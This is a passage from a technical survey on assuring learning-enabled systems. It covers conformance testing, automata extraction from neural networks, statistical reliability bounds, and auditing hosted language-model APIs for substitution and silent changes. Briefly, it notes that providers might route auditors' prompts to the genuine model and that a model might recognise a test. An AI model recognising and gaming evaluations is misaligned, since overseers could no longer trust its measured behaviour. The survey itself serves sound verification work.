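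Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (October 2026) set out a research agenda in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* for systems in which learned components control physical equipment. They want engineers to test the assembled system against explicit requirements instead of relying on a network's accuracy, and to write down what each component may assume and must deliver. A monitor would check those conditions during operation and transfer control to a simple, verified controller when they fail. TaxiNet's monitor lacks such a fallback. They also warn that some properties depend on physical states that no monitor can observe, such as the plane's true position, and that thresholds chosen through testing do not provide formal guarantees.

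The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works with them. Its central idea is learning assurance, which requires evidence about how developers produced a network as well as tests of the result. EASA describes this as a W-shaped process, which adds steps for the data and the training to the V-shaped diagram of ordinary software development, where each design step has a matching verification step. A black-box tester can't supply the evidence about development, because two networks with identical test results may come from very different data.

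Developers also have to define the conditions in which the learned component will operate, known as its operational design domain. For TaxiNet, they would have to decide whether to include darkness. If they do, they must deal with the 54% accuracy on dark headings; otherwise, the aircraft needs a way to recognise darkness and stop relying on the network. They would still face this choice if they left darkness out of the specification, as ioco allows. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that developers have had little guidance on defining these domains, and proposes a method.

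In November 2025, EASA began turning its approach into rules by proposing detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), this first proposal is a general framework, and a second, planned for 2026, would apply it to each field of aviation. A local requirement like TaxiNet's could be one of the requirements at the start of the W, since it connects a network's output to the safety of the plane. Showing that the network meets the requirement is harder, and EASA says that finding practicable ways to demonstrate compliance needs more research.

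## Recurrent networks read as finite automata

TaxiNet computes each estimate from a single picture, so a tester must cover many inputs but no history. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one input to the next, so its output can depend on every earlier input. Conformance testing suits devices with this kind of memory, but a finite set of tests can prove conformance only if the tester can bound the number of states the device might have.

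### Two ways of counting states

A computer stores each hidden number in a fixed number of bits, so a recurrent network on a real machine has finitely many states, which is more than the test hypothesis requires. But the count is too large to be useful to a tester. A network with 100 hidden numbers of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁴⁸¹. A language model's state is its history, and 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ histories.

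These counts treat two states as different even if they differ in only one bit. The difference matters to a tester only if some sequence of further inputs would produce different outputs from the two states. If no sequence does, merging them gives a smaller machine with the same behaviour. The relevant count is therefore the number of effective states, which are those left after all such merging.

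The size of a network doesn't reveal this number. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) describes a network with three hidden numbers that generates the letter *a* repeatedly and gives almost all its probability to the text with exactly 100 letters. One hidden number counts the letters, while the other two stay at zero until the count passes a threshold and then make the network stop. A finite automaton needs about a hundred states to do the same. With other constants, the change would come at the thousandth letter, so a network this small could behave like the tea machine that goes wrong only after a thousand coins.

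### Test suites that allow for extra states

The classical results on finite test suites concern Mealy machines, which are deterministic, have finitely many states and answer every input with an output. A recurrent network that gives a verdict after each letter fits this description. Vasilevskii and Chow independently found how to build a complete test suite for a Mealy machine when the tester knows a limit on the number of states. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, explain and extend their method. Suppose the specification has n states and the device may have up to k more. Each test then consists of:

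- an input sequence that leads to one of the n specified states
- any sequence of up to k + 1 further inputs
- an ending that distinguishes the expected state from other specified states.

The endings first show that the n opening sequences lead to n different states in the device, which leaves at most k others. The shortest path from the first n states to any of these others visits no state twice, so it takes at most k inputs. Each step out of that state takes one more input, and the ending checks where it leads.

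The middle part makes the suite very large because it has to include every possible input sequence up to the maximum length. With 5 specified states, 10 inputs and 10 extra states, that length is eleven inputs, which gives 10¹¹ middle parts of that length alone. Combining these with the five openings gives 5 × 10¹¹ sequences, each needing one to four endings, so the suite has on the order of 10¹² tests. Running them at a thousand per second would take about 30 years. Each additional state multiplies the number of tests by ten.

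Even ten extra states is a very small allowance for a network. Vaandrager and Melse point out that one extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states, and one 16-bit hidden number can multiply it by 65,536. If the tester allowed for all 10⁴⁸¹ states of the network above, writing down the number of tests would take about 10⁴⁸¹ digits.

No construction can avoid this growth for ioco. In *A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems*, Bonifacio and Moura (2019) prove that the worst-case size of an ioco-complete test suite grows at least as fast as 1.61ᵐ, where m is the number of states in the largest implementation allowed. For m = 100, 1.61ᵐ is about 5 × 10²⁰.

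Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with the assumption that every state of the device lies within k inputs of a state that the opening sequences reach. Their theorem also covers devices in which two openings lead to equivalent states, since the endings expose such devices. In the example with 5 states and 10 inputs, k = 2 requires roughly 5,000 to 20,000 tests. The classical theorem guarantees that these tests catch every faulty device with up to 7 states. The new theorem extends the guarantee to devices with up to 511 states that satisfy the assumption. For a model of a FreeBSD network server with 55 states and 13 inputs, the limit rises from 57 states to 9,309.

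Vasilevskii and Chow's original method has this stronger guarantee, but three other prominent methods don't always have it. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) proves a similar theorem for a broader class of automata.

The new assumption still excludes systems like the letter-counting network. The network's behaviour changes a hundred inputs from the start, and a specification that treats all letters alike provides no opening sequence that leads close to that change. An assumption about distance is more plausible for software than a limit of a few extra states, but Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often faulty systems satisfy it.

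### Learning the automaton

A tester can first try to find an automaton that behaves like the network, instead of comparing the network with a specification directly. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) does this with two kinds of query. In a membership query, the tester asks whether the black box accepts a particular word, meaning a sequence of input letters. In an equivalence query, the tester asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the answer must include a counterexample, which is a word on which the automaton and the box differ.

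Suppose a network accepts every string of zeros and ones that doesn't contain 000. The empty string, 0 and 1 are all accepted, so L* first proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything. The equivalence query returns 000 as a counterexample. The algorithm then has to separate the state before any input from the state after a 0, because adding 00 to the empty string gives an accepted string, while adding it to 0 gives 000, which is rejected. It continues until it has four states. Three record how many zeros have just occurred (none, one or two), and the automaton enters the fourth after 000 and stays there, rejecting the string whatever follows.

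L* finds the smallest correct automaton in polynomially many steps if one exists and L* receives correct answers to its membership and equivalence queries. The tester can answer a membership query by running the network, but nobody can answer an equivalence query exactly for a black box. A complete test suite could replace the equivalence query, but only if the tester assumes a bound on the number of states, and the suite can grow exponentially with the number of extra states that bound allows.

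Testing and learning are closely related for this reason. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) traces the connection to the early 1980s, when Budd and Angluin proposed that a test set is adequate if the model inferred from it is equivalent to the program. This standard is demanding, and a tester with a black box can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

### Black-box checking

A tester who wants to know only whether a device breaks a particular rule may not need a complete model. In 1999, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis combined learning and testing with model checking, which automatically searches a model for violations of a rule. Their method, black-box checking, checks every automaton that the learner proposes, including early, inaccurate ones. If the automaton breaks the rule, the tester runs the offending inputs on the device. If the device breaks the rule too, the tester has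 proved a fault. Otherwise, the device's output differs from the automaton's, and the learner uses the difference to improve the automaton. If the automaton obeys the rule, the tester looks for a difference between it and the device.

*Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested black-box checking on 77 models that earlier researchers had learned from real protocol software and embedded controllers. Where the full model could be learned, the method found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed by a tester who checks only the final model. Most of the reduction came from the search for differences, for which the method needed 1.9% of the queries.

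For a subset of the systems, Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with ordinary tests derived from the rule, following Tretmans. Black-box checking needed 260 queries on average to find a violation, while the ordinary tests needed 1,498. The ordinary tests missed the violations of about 30% of the rules.

The learned model can reveal rule violations even when it is far from complete. One industrial controller had 3,966 states, but automata averaging 29 states were enough to show that it broke 5 of its 17 rules. Across the set of 30 controllers that includes this one, the method found 94% of the violations, although Pellen and colleagues had to stop many runs early.

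None of these systems was a neural network, but the procedure needs only inputs and outputs, so it could test a network with a modest input alphabet. It would be better at refuting conformance than at certifying it. A violation that the tester has reproduced on the device is certain. When the procedure finds none, Pellen and colleagues report only that they found no evidence of one, because a stronger conclusion would again need something like a limit on the number of states.

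### Automata from trained networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L* to trained recurrent networks and answered the equivalence queries by inspecting the networks' hidden states. They divide the hidden-state space into regions, starting with just one, and treat each region as a state of a second automaton. A program explores this automaton and the one from L* in parallel until it finds a conflict, then runs the relevant words through the network. If the network's output differs from the L* automaton's, the program has found a counterexample. If the output is inconsistent with the division into regions, the program splits a region and starts again.

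Every counterexample found this way is real. But the two automata can agree while both differ from the network, so Weiss and colleagues don't claim that the final automaton is equivalent to the network. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs can't use this method.

Their results are the best evidence here that a trained network can have few effective states. They generated random automata with 10 states and a three-letter alphabet, and trained networks to imitate them. With a hidden size of 500, the three extracted automata had 10 states each, although a naive count at 16 bits would give such a network more than 10²⁴⁰⁰. Across the three hidden sizes tested, eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and one had 155. They agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random words, including words of 1,000 letters. Each extraction had a limit of 30 seconds. An older method,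 which divides the range of every hidden number into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states without finishing in 1,000 seconds.

These networks had learned simple languages well. Weiss and colleagues trained them to 100% accuracy on the training words and kept only those that scored at least 99.9% on a separate set, so the sample leaves out networks that had learned something else. The method worked less well on a network for recognising simple email addresses. This network had made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but the extraction soon revealed that it also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem". After almost three minutes, L* proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

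A network can also learn a language that needs unlimited memory. No finite automaton recognises correctly nested parentheses at every depth, because it would have to count the open ones. When Weiss and colleagues used L* to extract automata from two networks trained on this task, each counterexample added one level of nesting to the automaton, and the extractions reached depth 8 before the time limit. One extraction also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training examples correctly.

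Extraction tends to produce a small automaton when training has succeeded, but a certifier can't assume that it has. If extraction fails because the automaton keeps growing, a network that is supposed to follow a simple rule is probably following a different one.

### Guarantees from random words

A tester without access to the hidden numbers can answer an equivalence query by sampling. Angluin proposed a version of L* that accepts an automaton if it agrees with the black box on enough random words. The result is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability the two differ only on a small share of words. Mayr and Yovine adapted this version to neural networks and limited the automaton's number of states and the length of the words, because L* may never finish if no finite automaton matches the network.

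Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use sampling within black-box checking. They ask whether a network accepts only words that a specification allows. If ε is the tolerated probability of a wrongly accepted word and γ the tolerated risk that the guarantee is false, their proof requires this number of random words without an error:

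ln(2/γ) / (2ε²)

The published algorithm swaps ε and γ. For ε = 1% and γ = 5%, the correct formula gives about 18,400 words, which is a cautious estimate. If every word passes, 299 are enough, because a network with an error rate of 1% or more would pass them all less than 5% of the time.

The number of test words is manageable and requires no limit on the number of states, but the guarantee depends on how the tester draws the words. By default, Khmelnitsky and colleagues choose each letter at random and stop after each one with a fixed probability. If that probability is 5%, the average word has 19 letters, and the probability that a word has at least 1,000 letters is about 5 × 10⁻²³. A network that fails only after a thousand coins would therefore easily get the certificate. Conformance under ioco allows no errors, even on rare words, so even a valid guarantee of this kind doesn't establish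 it.

Random words are also poor at finding faults when the language is structured. When Weiss and colleagues replaced their equivalence check with random sampling on the parentheses task, the automata they got were correct only to a nesting depth of 2 or 3. For the email network, sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues found errors faster by letting the rule being checked guide the search than by sampling alone or by extracting an automaton first. Their method also often yields a family of errors. If the path to an error in the learned automaton contains a loop, the tester can repeat the loop to make longer words and try them on the network. For a network that checks documents with opening and closing tags, this could show that the network mishandles a repeated pattern rather than just one odd document.

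### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Even with access to all the weights of a recurrent network with unlimited precision, no program can decide in general whether the network is equivalent to a given automaton. For two deterministic finite automata, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that this comparison takes only polynomial time.

Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1995 that single-layer recurrent networks with rational weights can compute anything a computer can. As Chen and colleagues explain, one design with 886 hidden units can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Those networks use the saturated linear activation function and need time to compute after reading their input. Chen and colleagues study a more ordinary kind of network, which reads one symbol at a time, predicts the next and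 stops at the end of the text. It uses the common ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of such networks, whether both give the same probability to every text.

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a network of this kind is equivalent to a probabilistic automaton. Their automaton has one state and, after each letter, stops or continues with equal probability. They build a network that simulates a Turing machine in its hidden state and gives the same probabilities as the automaton until the machine halts. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent if and only if the machine never halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every machine.

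Restricting the question helps in theory more than in practice. Marzouk and de la Higuera obtain these results:

| Question about a network and a probabilistic automaton | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do they agree on every text? | One hidden layer, ReLU, rational weights | Undecidable |
| Do they agree on every text up to a given length? | The same | EXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists |
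| Do their probabilities for some text differ by more than c? | The network's probabilities add up to 1 | Decidable |
| Do they differ by more than c on a text up to a given length? | The same, even with finite precision | NP-hard |

The third question is decidable because a program can list texts until those remaining have a total probability below c under both models. None of the remaining texts can then produce a difference greater than c.

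These theorems rule out a method that works for all networks, but they don't rule out analysing a particular one. Real networks also have finite precision, so a program could in principle compare every reachable state with the automaton. The obstacle is then the number of states, 10⁴⁸¹, rather than undecidability. In both cases, showing that a network conforms remains difficult even when its weights are published.

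### Transformers, logs and measurements

Modern language models are transformers, which don't carry a fixed-size hidden state from one token to the next. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) extends the method for recurrent networks by using the transformer's internal representations in place of the hidden state. According to *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025), this approach first approximates the transformer by a deterministic machine with a continuous state, then converts that machine into a finite automaton.

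There are also exact results for simplified transformers. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) surveys work that uses logic and automata to establish what transformers can compute. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) reports, for example, that models in which each position attends to a single earlier one recognise exactly the star-free languages. Finite automata can recognise all of these languages and also some that aren't star-free, such as the set of strings with an even number of ones. The result limits what a whole class of models can do, but a tester can't learn from it which automaton a particular trained model matches.

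*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* proposes modeling language models as weighted automata in order to verify them. Each transition in a weighted automaton has a numerical weight, so the automaton can represent how likely each continuation is. Engineers can also compose weighted automata, which they can't do with the networks themselves.

But a general-purpose language model that can quote text must have many effective states. Suppose it can repeat any text of 1,000 tokens on request. Then any two different texts must leave it in different states, because the same request produces different outputs. The model therefore has at least 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ effective states, which can't be merged without changing its output. A small automaton can describe the model only if the tester ignores most of what the model writes, for instance by recording only which of five commands it sends to another program.

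Inputs and outputs must also be grouped in this way when they are measurements. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) presents MELA, a tool that automates the grouping of inputs and learns from recorded runs instead of querying the system. A decision tree divides each numerical input into intervals that help predict the system's output, and the learner then merges compatible states. For a commercial system that detects network attacks, MELA divided the number of data flows into three intervals, with boundaries at 454 and 3,500. For this system and an autopilot, MELA's automata had on average 49% fewer states and transitions than those built on experts' intervals, and were 42% more accurate.

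If two runs look identical after the grouping but lead to different outputs, MELA makes the intervals finer. In effect, this tests the uniformity hypothesis that failed on TaxiNet's pictures, but only on the recorded data. When finer intervals don't resolve a conflict, MELA deletes the runs that conflict with the most others. It deleted only 0.1% of the runs in these studies. Deleting them is sensible if noise caused the conflicts, but in a safety assessment, a rare run that contradicts the others may reveal the fault the tester is looking for.

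MELA scores conformance as the percentage of unseen test runs that the automaton reproduces. Once the score passes a user-set threshold, the tool checks the system's requirements on the automaton. The score helps users decide whether to collect more data, but it is much weaker than conformance under ioco, where a single forbidden output is a failure. With a threshold of 95%, the automaton could be wrong about one test run in twenty, and a requirement proved for the automaton might fail in those runs. Ayoughi and colleagues do check reported violations against the recorded runs, to identify those introduced by merging states.

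An extracted automaton could also supply the transition system that the quotient lacked when the known part was a network. For a recurrent network with a small alphabet, L* may produce an automaton with ten states. Since the automaton may still differ from the network, it is safer to use it as a draft of the known part's specification c in the quotient by Beneš and colleagues than to divide by it directly. The engineer could allow additional outputs in c wherever little evidence supports the automaton, but this would make the specification for the missing part stricter.

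## A language model behind an interface: random outputs and silent changes

An automaton extracted from a network describes that network only until somebody changes it. Developers who build on a large language model often can't prevent such changes, because another company runs the model on its own computers. The developers send text to the company's interface, or API, and get text back.

Conformance testing assumes that a tester can judge outputs against an allowed set and that the device stays the same between tests. Both assumptions are in doubt for a language model behind an interface, because its outputs are partly random and the company running it can change the model without announcing it.

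### An allowed set and a random choice

At each step, the model computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling rule then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, while a temperature near zero gives almost all of the probability to the token with the highest score. At any temperature above zero, every token has some probability, and so does every text. Some providers exclude the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes many texts impossible, but not necessarily the ones a specification forbids.

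Suppose a hosted model handles typed orders for the drinks machine, and the specification forbids it to promise a free drink. If the model makes that promise once in 10³⁰ conversations, the promise belongs to out(i after σ) and the model doesn't conform, although no tester will ever see the failure. If the engineer allows the promise instead, even a model that makes it in every second conversation conforms. Plain ioco can't permit the promise only below a given rate. An engineer can still enforce an absolute ban on outputs that ordinary code can recognise and block, but other requirements need a limit on how often the model may break them.

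### Testing frequencies as well as outputs

*ioco theory for probabilistic automata* (Gerhold and Stoelinga, 2015) defines pioco, a relation that extends ioco to systems with probabilities. Their later paper, *Model-based testing of probabilistic systems* (2017), adds full proofs and case studies.

In their models, an input leads to one of several next states with stated probabilities, and the system chooses its outputs in the same way. Some choices have no probabilities, such as which button a user presses or which option a developer picks. A scheduler is a rule that settles these choices, possibly at random, on the basis of the history so far. Under a given scheduler, every trace has a probability, and together these probabilities form a trace distribution. The definition is:

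i **pioco** s if and only if, for every length k and every trace distribution D of s of length k, outcont_i(D) ⊆ outcont_s(D)

Here outcont_i(D) is the set of trace distributions of i that agree with D for the first k steps and then add one output, where silence again counts as an output. The definition has the same form as ioco's but uses trace distributions instead of traces. For systems without probabilities, the two relations are the same.

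Each device gets the ordinary ioco verdict on its functional behaviour and a separate statistical verdict. For the statistical verdict, the tester runs the test many times, resets the device after each run, and counts how often each trace occurs. The device passes this statistical test if some scheduler of the specification makes these counts plausible.

Gerhold and Stoelinga illustrate this with a music player that has to choose between two songs with equal probability. The tester presses "shuffle", records the next two songs, and repeats this 100 times:

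| Songs played | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 15 | 25 |
| 1, then 2 | 24 | 25 |
| 2, then 1 | 26 | 25 |
| 2, then 2 | 35 | 25 |

The chi-square score is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over the four rows, which is 4 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 4 = 8.08. The tester compares it with a limit that depends on the significance level α, the accepted risk of failing a correct device. For α = 10% the limit is 6.25, so the player fails, even though the specification allows every song it played. If the specification had required song 1 only 40% of the time, the score would be 0.26 and the player would pass.

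The choice of α can change the verdict. At α = 1%, the limit rises to 11.34, and the same 100 runs pass against the original specification. At α = 10%, a correct device has an 88% chance of failing at least one of twenty independent tests.

Small deviations take many runs to find. Gerhold and Stoelinga also tested a protocol in which two devices toss coins to elect a leader. With 100,000 runs, they caught a version whose coins had a 49% chance instead of the specified 50%. Its score was 99, above the limit of about 17. With 10,000 runs, the expected score would be only about 19, so a tester would often miss the fault. They prove that the method can find any deviation with enough runs, but the number needed depends on the size of the deviation, which the tester doesn't know.

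Applying pioco to a language model again means reasoning from the definitions. Nobody can write down the right probability for every text, so the engineer has to group the replies, for example into those that promise a free drink and those that don't. If the specification sets the probability of such a promise at exactly 1%, a model that makes it in only 0.1% of conversations fails, because the frequencies don't match. The engineer can instead specify two options, one with no such promises and one with 1%, and leave the choice to the scheduler. A scheduler may choose at random, so any rate from 0 to 1% conforms.

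Passing this test is weak evidence when there are few runs. The significance level limits the risk of failing a good model, but a certifier worries more about passing a bad one. A model that makes the promise in 2% of conversations has a 13% chance of completing 100 of them without doing so.

### What a clean record proves

To limit the second risk, the tester can work out which failure rates a clean record makes implausible. If the model fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

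p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 runs produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%. The same calculation, with a tolerated error rate of 1%, gave the figure of 299 random words for a recurrent network.

Safety engineers often state their targets in hours. To show that a component fails at most once in 10⁹ hours, a tester needs about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA made a similar calculation for a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

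A language model is easier to test than a flight computer in one respect, because the tester can run many identical copies and doesn't have to wait for real orders to arrive. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target of one failure in 10⁹ hours, if each test took a tenth of a second. They warn that slow systems usually take longer than that to process an input, and that somebody has to decide whether each answer is correct. A model that receives one order an hour would need three billion test orders to meet the target, and someone or something would have to judge every reply.

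Repairs add to the testing needed, because a retrained model starts again with no clean runs. Butler and Finelli ask whether the trend over successive repairs could replace the missing tests. In one program, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the flight target after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Testing can support a modest claim such as one failure in a thousand runs.

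### Adding up five parts

Suppose a system has five learned parts, each with 3,000 clean runs, and their specifications are mutually accepting. A run of the whole system can go wrong only if at least one part breaks its own specification during that run. The system's failure rate is therefore at most the sum of the parts' failure rates, which gives a bound of 5 × 0.1% = 0.5% per run.

Each of the five bounds has up to a 5% risk of being wrong, and these risks also add up, so the confidence that all five are right may be as low as 75%. To keep 95% joint confidence, the tester can require 99% confidence for each part, which takes about 4,600 clean runs per part.

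An engineer who has the test records, and not just the five bounds, can do better. If the parts have failure rates p₁ to p₅ and the tests are independent, the probability that all 15,000 runs are clean is at most

e^(−3000 × (p₁ + … + p₅))

The probability of getting all five clean records falls below 5% once the sum of the rates exceeds 0.1%. Together, the records therefore bound the overall failure rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence, one fifth of the sum of the separate bounds.

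All of this requires test inputs that resemble what each part receives inside the system. Suppose one kind of input makes up 1% of a part's tests but 20% of what the other parts send it, and the part fails on 5% of those inputs and on no others. Its failure rate is then 0.05% in the tests, which is within the bound of 0.1%, but 1% in the system.

A part's failure rate depends on the source of its inputs, so an engineer can't always replace one part and leave the others alone, as the earlier theorems allowed. When the engineer replaces one language model, the next one in the chain receives differently worded messages, and the old bound on its failure rate may no longer hold.

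The engineer could also run the assembled system 3,000 times. If all runs are clean, this gives the same bound of 0.1% with a fifth of the runs, and every part automatically receives the right inputs. Separate tests are still useful for locating faults, or when running the whole system is too expensive or dangerous.

### Different answers at temperature zero

On a hosted service, a language model's outputs often vary even at temperature zero. That setting should remove the randomness, because the model then always picks the token with the highest score, and the earlier example of a deterministic model in the drinks machine relied on this. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini produced different outputs for the same prompt about a quarter of the time, compared with under a tenth for the smaller llama3.1-8b.

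Rounding can make a language model give different outputs for the same input. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the shape of the batch affects the order of the additions. If the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, this small difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

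Rounding only partly explains why repeated requests can give different outputs, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work by He and others at Thinking Machines Lab. The server can give the same result every time for the same batch, but a repeated request is usually processed in a different batch. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities across several processors and batch sizes. It was significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 and 1, so a model's output varies most where no token is clearly the most likely.

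Formally, the other users' requests are an input that the tester neither sends nor sees. Under plain ioco, the tester can handle this by treating the model as nondeterministic. For the statistical verdict, Gerhold and Stoelinga also assume that the same trace distribution governs every run. A tester who does all the runs at night, when the server is quiet, may sample a different distribution from the one customers get in the afternoon. Spreading the runs over a week would help. A developer who controls the server can also use software whose results don't depend on the batch.

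### Checking which model answers

A provider might also serve a different model from the one it advertises, perhaps because a smaller or less precise version is cheaper to run. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether replies from the provider and from a reference copy of the model came from the same distribution. They sent both the same prompts and compared the replies position by position. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four in simulations (median power 77.4%).

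In the summer of 2024, they then audited 31 endpoints (a model as offered by a particular provider) for four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven produced text that differed detectably from the published model's. But a difference doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their accuracies were.

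Unofficial resellers seem to be a bigger problem. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 24 endpoints from three services that resell access to well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's replies with the typical replies of known models. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official interface and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues stress that failing the fingerprint test supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it, and that an endpoint may pass today and behave differently later.

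Substitution is harder to detect when the provider does it for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers this case, and also a provider that recognises an auditor's prompts and sends them to the genuine model. The auditor therefore needs prompts that look like ordinary use. (A model that itself recognises a test is a different problem.)

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test for partial substitution. It has to allow for honest differences, since providers choose their own temperatures, word-repetition penalties and hidden instructions, usually without documenting them. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model, and proceeds in three steps:

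1. Calculate how surprising each reply is under the advertised model. The score is z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ², summed over the tokens. Here s is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, and H and σ² are the mean and variance of that quantity if the model itself had chosen the token.
2. Find the temperature at which the scores average zero over all replies. This removes differences that affect every reply, such as an unusual setting.
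3. Count the replies that still score above 3, and compare the count with a threshold based on 16 to 19 honest configurations.

On 26 honest endpoints, an audit of 200 requests gave a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. Two older tests, recalibrated to allow for the same honest configurations, had no power at all to detect 10% substitution in short replies. The new test did much better, but its power depended on the substitute. These are its detection rates when another model answered 10% of the requests meant for Qwen3.8-27B:

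| Substitute | Short replies, 200 requests | Short replies, 400 requests | Long replies, 200 requests | Long replies, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows cover the previous release of the same model, which a customer would also get if a provider delayed an update.

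The auditor has to decide in advance which differences to allow. When Mei and colleagues left word-repetition penalties off the list of allowed differences, the developer's own endpoint failed 27% of the audits on short replies. An endpoint documented as adding its own instructions failed 79% of audits on short replies and 99% on long ones. Whether those failures are false alarms depends on what the customer needs. A certifier would probably want the audit to flag hidden instructions, because they can change how a model handles orders.

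Even the best of these tests cannot detect substitution at rates low enough to maintain a failure bound of 0.1%. If the provider later sends 5% of requests to a model that might always fail, the bound for the service rises to about 5.1%. To keep the bound near 0.1%, the auditor would have to rule out substitution rates as low as one request per thousand. At that rate, a sample of 200 requests has an 82% chance of containing no substituted replies. The bound from the 3,000 clean runs already accounts for any substitution that was happening during those runs, as long as the provider treated the tester like any other customer.

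### Watching for silent changes

A developer without a copy of the model can still compare the service with its past behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, did this with a single output token per request. Their method could detect one step of further training at a thousandth of the cost of earlier audits, but it requires token probabilities, which many providers don't reveal.

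Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed this requirement by using the near-ties between tokens that make models unstable at temperature zero. Almost any change to the model breaks a tie between two tokens, whereas a small change has no visible effect if one token clearly leads. The method therefore searches for very short prompts that get different answers when sent three times, and records 50 answers to each of five such prompts. Later it requests three more answers to each prompt and compares them with the record.

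A single prompt would cause many false alarms, because when two tokens are equally likely, three answers in a row are the same a quarter of the time. Using five prompts reduces the false alarms. In controlled experiments, the method ranked a model changed by a single training step above an unchanged one 87% of the time.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found eight. One matched an entry in the provider Together AI's public changelog, which showed that requests for one Mistral model had been redirected to a different model. The other seven have no confirmed explanation. The method needs suitable prompts, which they could find for only 73% to 78% of a larger set of 131 endpoints.

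Some changes are accidental. Chauvin and colleagues recall that in 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone identified the bugs, which at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A developer who had tied a certificate to the model's version number would have noticed nothing, because the version hadn't changed.

### The terms of a certificate and the price of renewing it

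A certificate for a hosted model therefore has to name more than the model. It could be tied to:

- a dated version, or preferably a particular set of weights on a server that the developer controls
- the temperature, other sampling settings and any instructions placed before the user's text
- the software and type of processor that run the model
- the source of the test inputs
- an expiry date, with earlier expiry if a monitor detects a change.

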